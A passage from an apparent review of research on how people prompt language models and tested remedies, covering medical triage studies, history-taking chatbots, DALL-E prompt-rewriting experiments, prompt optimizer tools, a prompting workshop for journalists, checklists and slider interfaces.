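The trial also connected participants to the models through APIs, rather than through ChatGPT or a medical product with its own system prompt. This may matter because *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that the same OpenAI model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards in the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health. A well-designed medical product might have done better than the models in the trial.

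### Newer models and patients' wording

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether newer models do worse when a case is worded as a patient might put it. They were responding to a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the study's emergency tests. That study's exam-style prompt required the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

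In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on 17 cases of their own. The models chose the right urgency 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free answers, compared with 63.6% with exam-style prompts. The researchers later tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 cases from the original study. The advantage disappeared, as these accuracies in per cent show:

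| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, structured | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Patient-style | 84.4 | 78.7 |

The researchers have accordingly dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

The differences are all small, so everyday wording hardly worsened these models' results when the message contained all the facts. A clinician had checked that it did. This suggests that the main problem with the Oxford participants' prompts was missing information, although the models they used were older and may have been more sensitive to wording.

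The format of the answer mattered much more in the four clearest emergencies. With patient-style messages, the models recommended too little urgency in 21% of cases when they had to choose a letter, but in 50% when they answered freely. All the free answers marked as too low recommended seeing a doctor soon, and many added a condition, such as going to hospital at once if a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A test with a single message can't show whether a patient would check or report it.

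### Taking a history before giving advice

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter, so they take a history by asking about symptoms, earlier illnesses and medicines. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that chatbots should do the same before giving advice. They cite a 1975 study in which doctors wrote down a diagnosis for 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. This diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases.

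Hua and colleagues wrote four cases, most of which open with a harmless-sounding message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Later messages reveal a danger. In the leg case, it is a swollen calf after a long journey, which could mean a blood clot. They tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about the most urgent matters first, none of the first replies did this.

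However, the models didn't always ask the right questions. In another case, a patient with diabetes suspects food poisoning but has skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. The simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up early in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned the skipped injection, every model identified the danger. The study covered only four cases and ran each combination once, so it can't show how common this failure is.

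People also have to notice the questions and answer them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues studied this at Google in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), with people who asked about their own health. All ten participants replied when a chatbot asked several questions before giving any answer, but only one of ten replied directly when a later version put its questions inside or after long answers. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical questions to think about.

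The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for details and displayed its questions separately from its answers. They compared it with the ordinary model in a randomised test with 130 people. The new version asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies, and the ordinary model did so in 8%. Participants found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study didn't measure whether the advice was correct or what people did with it.

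### Real patients and 2025 models

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with members of the public and a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an appointment.

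AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses it to choose the next question. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct any mistakes. The final diagnosis was on its list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

That 90% suggests that a system that takes a history can get most of the information it needs from real patients. In the Oxford trial, a relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of conversations. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the patients and conditions differed and the Boston study had no control group. In Boston, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the patients had to use a computer instead of a phone. Doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot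 took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

The Boston study also didn't test whether patients could judge the list themselves, since each of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Even doctors find it difficult to judge a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they accepted its answer only 64.3% of the time. They accepted correct advice more often if it came with a source that supported it (77% compared with 34%), but such sources also reduced how often they resisted wrong advice, from 92% to 35%.

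Medical training seems to help people use these models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students may be better than the public at describing a case and recognising the right answer, but the cases in this trial were also very different from Oxford's.

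Bean told the New York Times that users shouldn't necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, puts more emphasis on teaching the public how to use chatbots.

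## Training users and rewriting their prompts: remedies tested

Developers can teach people to write better prompts. They can also build software that rewrites prompts, asks users questions, or offers sliders instead of typing. Which remedy helps depends on why a person is struggling. Some people don't know what to ask for, while others leave out information, word a request badly or fail to notice that an answer is wrong.

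### Copying a picture

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which studied automatic rewriting with image generators. Participants were recruited online in December 2023. Each was shown one of 15 pictures, such as a photograph of a building, and tried to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. They had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They received $4, plus another $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

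The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems, without saying which:

- DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator
- DALL-E 3, its successor
- DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt before it reached the generator

OpenAI's API rewrote DALL-E 3 prompts by default. For people assigned to use DALL-E 3 without rewriting, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, which greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't eliminate it. None of the systems remembered earlier prompts, so every prompt had to describe the whole image.

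The researchers scored each generated image using CLIP, a neural network that represents an image as a list of numbers. The score measured how closely the image's list matched the target's, with 1 being a perfect match. Since the same prompt can produce different pictures, they generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average DALL-E 3 score would be higher than about 58% of DALL-E 2 scores.

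Some of that gain could come from the better generator and some from better prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues later ran people's prompts through both generators:

gain from the model = DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 − the same prompts on DALL-E 2 = 0.0084

gain from the prompts = DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 − DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 = 0.0079

The model therefore accounts for 51% of the gain and people's prompts for 48%. (The researchers estimated each figure separately, so they don't add up exactly.)

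People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. The proportion of nouns and adjectives stayed the same, so the extra words probably described more of the picture. These prompts brought no clear improvement when run on DALL-E 2, apparently because it couldn't use the added detail. Nobody had told the participants what their generator could do, so they learned by trying prompts and looking at the results.

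The 48% figure is imprecise. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.024, the gain from prompts could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small part of the total improvement to nearly all of it. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt their prompts to a better model, but weak evidence that this adaptation accounts for half of the improvement.

Trial and error worked better here than it did for the people who built the recipe bot, partly because of the task. Each participant could see the target next to the latest attempt, so they knew what they wanted and could tell when a tree was missing. Their prompt also only had to work for one picture. People in the Oxford trial had no correct diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's suggestions.

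The newer generator helped most where scores were lowest, with an estimated gain of about 0.022 at the bottom of the range and 0.011 at the top. This was mainly because the model itself improved results more for weak prompts. The researchers found no clear evidence that adapting prompts mostly benefited people who were already doing well.

### How rewriting got in the way

People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still did better than people with DALL-E 2, but only by 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed more than half of the benefit of the newer model:

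(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 58%

The true loss may be somewhat larger, since GPT-4 also rewrote a few prompts in the comparison group.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report that when they read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. As an invented example, suppose the target shows a white mug on a bare wooden table, and the participant types "a white mug on a bare wooden table". A program that rewrites prompts to get attractive pictures might turn this into "a white ceramic mug of steaming coffee on a rustic wooden table, beside an open book, in warm morning light". The picture will now contain steam, a book and sunlight, which the participant had left out because the target doesn't contain them.

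Hidden rewriting also makes such mistakes hard to correct. The participant sees the book but not the wording that produced it, and may conclude that DALL-E 3 tends to add books to tables. GPT-4 also rewrites any correction they type, such as "no book".

GPT-4 never received the target picture, so everything it added was a guess. Rewriting can fix poor wording and give ideas to someone who doesn't know what to ask for, but it can't supply information that only the user has.

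### Designing a logo

A guess does less harm when many results would be acceptable. In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three systems, asking 1,857 people to design logos for imaginary organisations. One was a family brewery in Vermont whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. This time GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a score for each logo.

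Converting both experiments' results into standard deviations gives these rough figures:

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain with DALL-E 3 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Gain from the model | 0.10 (51%) | 0.53 (93%) |
| Gain from people's prompts | 0.09 (48%) | 0.04 (7%) |
| Further change when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts | −0.11 | +0.02 |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters a lot when the goal is fixed but plays a limited role in open-ended creative work. Prompts did account for a much smaller share of the improvement in the logo experiment, but mostly because DALL-E 3 was so much better than DALL-E 2 at logos. The gain from prompts differed by only about 0.05 standard deviations between the two experiments, and the gain for logos is small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is approximate because the scores measure different things in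 each experiment.

The logo scoring may also have missed some of the value of prompting. GPT-4.1 nano scored how well each logo met the client's brief, but was not given any information about what the participant was trying to make. Someone who used five attempts to get a rounder tree would get no credit for it. The researchers tried to check the model's scores by having people rate about 19,000 pairs, but the raters disagreed with each other too much for their ratings to serve as a standard.

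Jahani and colleagues write in their summary that rewriting prompts can "modestly improve performance" when it suits the task. Their evidence is a 3.2% increase for logos, with a margin of error from −5.6% to 12.1%, so rewriting may not have improved them, though it seems to have done little harm.

### Prompt improvers for developers

DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts without the user's knowledge. AI companies also offer prompt-rewriting tools that developers choose to run, and the developers can read and edit the rewritten prompt.

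Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) introduced a tool that turns a task description into a prompt template. Anthropic designed it partly for people new to prompt engineering, but says it works best when the description details the task and the desired format. A beginner who would forget a requirement when writing a prompt, such as how to round numbers, will probably leave it out of the description too.

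Anthropic later added a tool that improves an existing prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console*, the user supplies the prompt and says which aspects need work. Claude then plans the changes, writes a draft and revises it in less than a minute. The tool doesn't test the new prompt against a benchmark. Since optimised prompts did worse than the originals in many of the 2026 tests, a developer still has to compare the two. In the help page *I’ve been using other large language models (LLMs) to power my product*, Anthropic also recommends the tool for adapting prompts written for other companies' models.

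OpenAI's tool needs more preparation. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt optimizer*, the user must provide at least three responses, each with a person's judgement or a score from an automatic grader. The tool can also use written criticism, much as GEPA does. Three responses are enough to run the tool but too few to test the new prompt. PromptLayer, which sells software for managing prompts, describes a simpler mode that needs only a pasted draft. The mode that uses example responses is part of OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

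A member of the public with one question usually has no set of judged responses. They could use an improver that needs only a draft prompt, but like the rewriting in the image experiment, it would have no information about what the draft leaves out. Reading the new version should help, because the user can delete details they never asked for. An unexpected detail could also remind them of something they do want to specify.

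### A two-hour workshop

Training can improve people's wording and remind them to include background information. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, by Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, reports on a workshop for 29 science journalists in Switzerland. They were experienced professionals, and 14 had doctorates, but none gave themselves the top rating for expertise in using language models.

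In April 2024, the journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical article into a social media post of up to 280 characters. They then spent two hours learning, among other things, to give examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning and refine a prompt over several attempts. Afterwards they wrote a post about a different article. One article was about whether admission to a psychiatric hospital prevents suicide attempts, and the other about gun violence and suicidal thoughts among Black Americans. Half the journalists started with each.

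One of the researchers read the conversations and recorded which techniques each journalist used:

| Technique | Journalists before training (of 29) | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding context | 12 | 20 |
| Refining over several attempts | 16 | 21 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Giving examples | 1 | 1 |

The journalists changed how they prompted, but the lesson on using examples had no visible effect. The recipe-bot participants had also avoided examples. The journalists may have thought an example unnecessary for such a short post, though, and a longer course may work better, as it may have for some of the educators who built chatbots.

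Four academics then graded the posts without knowing which ones came after the training. They took off points for errors, such as presenting a correlation as a cause, and added points for useful detail, such as a limitation of the research. After the training, the average grade rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for the psychiatric article but fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for the gun violence article. The paper describes both changes as non-significant in its text, but its results table gives p-values below 0.05 for both.

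Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have been more like the psychiatric article, or that repeated prompts about gun violence may have triggered ChatGPT's safety restrictions. Rearranging the grades by group points to a simpler explanation:

| Group | Psychiatric article | Gun violence article |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the psychiatric article | −1.31 (before training) | −0.62 (after training) |
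| Started with the gun violence article | −0.69 (after training) | 0.13 (before training) |

The journalists who started with the gun violence article got better grades on both articles. With only about 15 people in each group, one group could easily have been better at the task by chance. The average grade across the two articles was −0.59 before training and about −0.66 after it, so the training seems to have made almost no difference to accuracy and depth.

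The researchers also had 285 members of the public rate the posts on ten qualities, including clarity and trustworthiness. The only clear change was that the psychiatric posts were rated as having more depth after training, averaging 4.70 out of 7 instead of 4.10. That is one result out of 20, and again the earlier and later posts about this article came from different journalists.

The journalists' rating of their own expertise rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Without an untrained comparison group, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the lesson rather than from using ChatGPT for an afternoon. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which may be chance, and one journalist complained that its writing was like a "secondary school dissertation". Training might help people judge answers by making them more critical, but the study was too small to show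 whether it does. Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that detecting effects this small would take about 222 participants.

### Checklists

A checklist takes less time than a workshop. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared plain prompts with prompts rewritten according to a checklist, which covered the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. In a third version, the model had to ask questions before it answered. Ghosh and two colleagues tried these on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and scored each answer from 0 to 8 for completeness, correctness, clarity and compliance with the request. The average scores were:

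| Task | Plain prompt | With checklist | With questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.67 | 7.83 | 5.50 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 7.17 | 6.50 |
| Explanation | 6.50 | 7.33 | 7.00 |
| Summary | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| All tasks | 5.67 | 7.50 | 6.67 |

Ghosh attributes the improvement to better prompt structure, but the checklist prompts also contained much more information. The plain planning prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe." The checklist version specified seven days for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving. The plain coding prompt was "Generate code for user input," while the checklist version asked for a Python program that tests whether a text reads the same backwards. Rewording the plain prompt could not have led a model to that program. This task showed the largest gain, which fits the finding that missing facts were a major reason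 beginning programmers failed.

The people who scored the answers also knew which kind of prompt had produced them, and each scored only one company's model. The paper claims in its title to reduce back-and-forth, but the study couldn't measure this for plain prompts. Nobody followed up after a weak answer, so every plain prompt counted as a single exchange.

A checklist like this mainly helps people who know which details matter but forget to include them. The heading "context" might remind a traveller to mention their budget, but it probably wouldn't lead a patient to mention that a headache came on suddenly if they didn't know that this matters.

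### Questions before the answer

A model that asks questions can help with that problem. In Ghosh's comparison, asking questions first raised the average score by one point over a plain prompt, but the checklist raised it more.

The model usually asked three questions, while the checklist prompt for the holiday contained about nine details. The person answering could have covered several details at once, but was still likely to supply fewer than nine. More or better questions might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't mean that questions are an inferior way to get information.

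The benefit also depended on the model. With Claude, questions scored slightly higher than the checklist (7.38 compared with 7.25). With Grok, they hardly improved on the plain prompt (5.50 compared with 5.38). Ghosh reports that Grok's questions were often relevant, but its final answers sometimes strayed from the original task.

Each round of questions also requires an extra message from the user. That is worthwhile when planning a holiday, where the budget changes the whole plan, but tiresome for someone who wants a quick summary and would accept almost any version. A model has to determine when a question is worthwhile, and in the tests with incomplete programming problems, models often missed the gaps that mattered.

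Asking users questions helps little if they don't yet know what they want. Someone who has never thought about the tone of a letter may have no answer when a model asks about it, and might find it easier to choose between finished versions.

### Sliders in place of words

Graphical controls let people make such choices without describing them. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Malleable Prompting, a tool that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and the number becomes a counter. Other phrases can become menus or on-off switches.

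The slider works by changing the probability of each possible next token. The program calculates the probability twice, once with "funny" in the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates or reduces the difference:

log P(token) = log P(without "funny") + λ × [log P(with "funny") − log P(without "funny")]

The slider sets λ between 0 and 3. The word "funny" has no effect at 0 and its normal effect at 1. Suppose a silly word has a probability of 1% without "funny" and 2% with it. Each further increase of 1 in λ doubles the probability again, to 4% at λ = 2 and 8% at λ = 3. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

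The method gives finer control than adding words such as "very". One participant said that when they used an ordinary prompt to ask for a shorter text, they hoped for half the length and got a fifth. But the method requires the probabilities of all tokens, so the researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model they could run themselves.

An automatic test compared the sliders with prompts that stated a level in numbers, such as "formality: 2/7". With perfect control, moving up one level would raise the perceived strength of the style by one point. In ratings by GPT-5 mini, perceived strength rose by 0.61 points with the sliders and by 0.32 with the written numbers.

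Zhang and colleagues then had 12 people try to reproduce the style of given texts, using both the new tool and an ordinary chat with the same model. Each text had four features to match, such as a formal tone or a list of bullet points. Participants matched an average of 3.61 features with the tool and 3.31 with chat, a small difference but probably not due to chance (p = 0.036). They felt much more in control with the tool, rating their sense of control 6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for chat. Eight of the 12 said they would often still prefer plain prompting for simple tasks.

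These participants all used language models every day and rated their prompting experience at 5.17 out of 7 on average. Novices might gain more because they have more trouble finding the right words, or less because they have to learn a new interface. The experiment also gave participants a text to imitate, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

The tool can also help people who don't know what to ask for by expanding a short prompt with suggestions, such as a humorous tone or a table comparing two phones, which the user can adjust or remove. All 12 participants valued this feature. It is a form of automatic rewriting, but users can see the additions and easily undo them, unlike in the image experiment.

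DimSteer, the program that finds the main differences between 30 versions of a text, also helps with this difficulty. Before showing participants its sliders, Mallavarapu and Gu asked them to write down what they wanted to change. One participant wanted a message to be more "straight to the point" and recognised that wish in a slider called "directness". Another was unsure what to ask for, and chose the sliders "vividness" and "sensory" as worth trying.

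The sliders sometimes changed qualities other than the one on the label. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 when asked whether each slider changed only the labeled quality, which is not reliably above the midpoint. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that highlighted the differences between versions, so they could see what else had changed. This view helps users judge style, but not whether a statement in the text is true.
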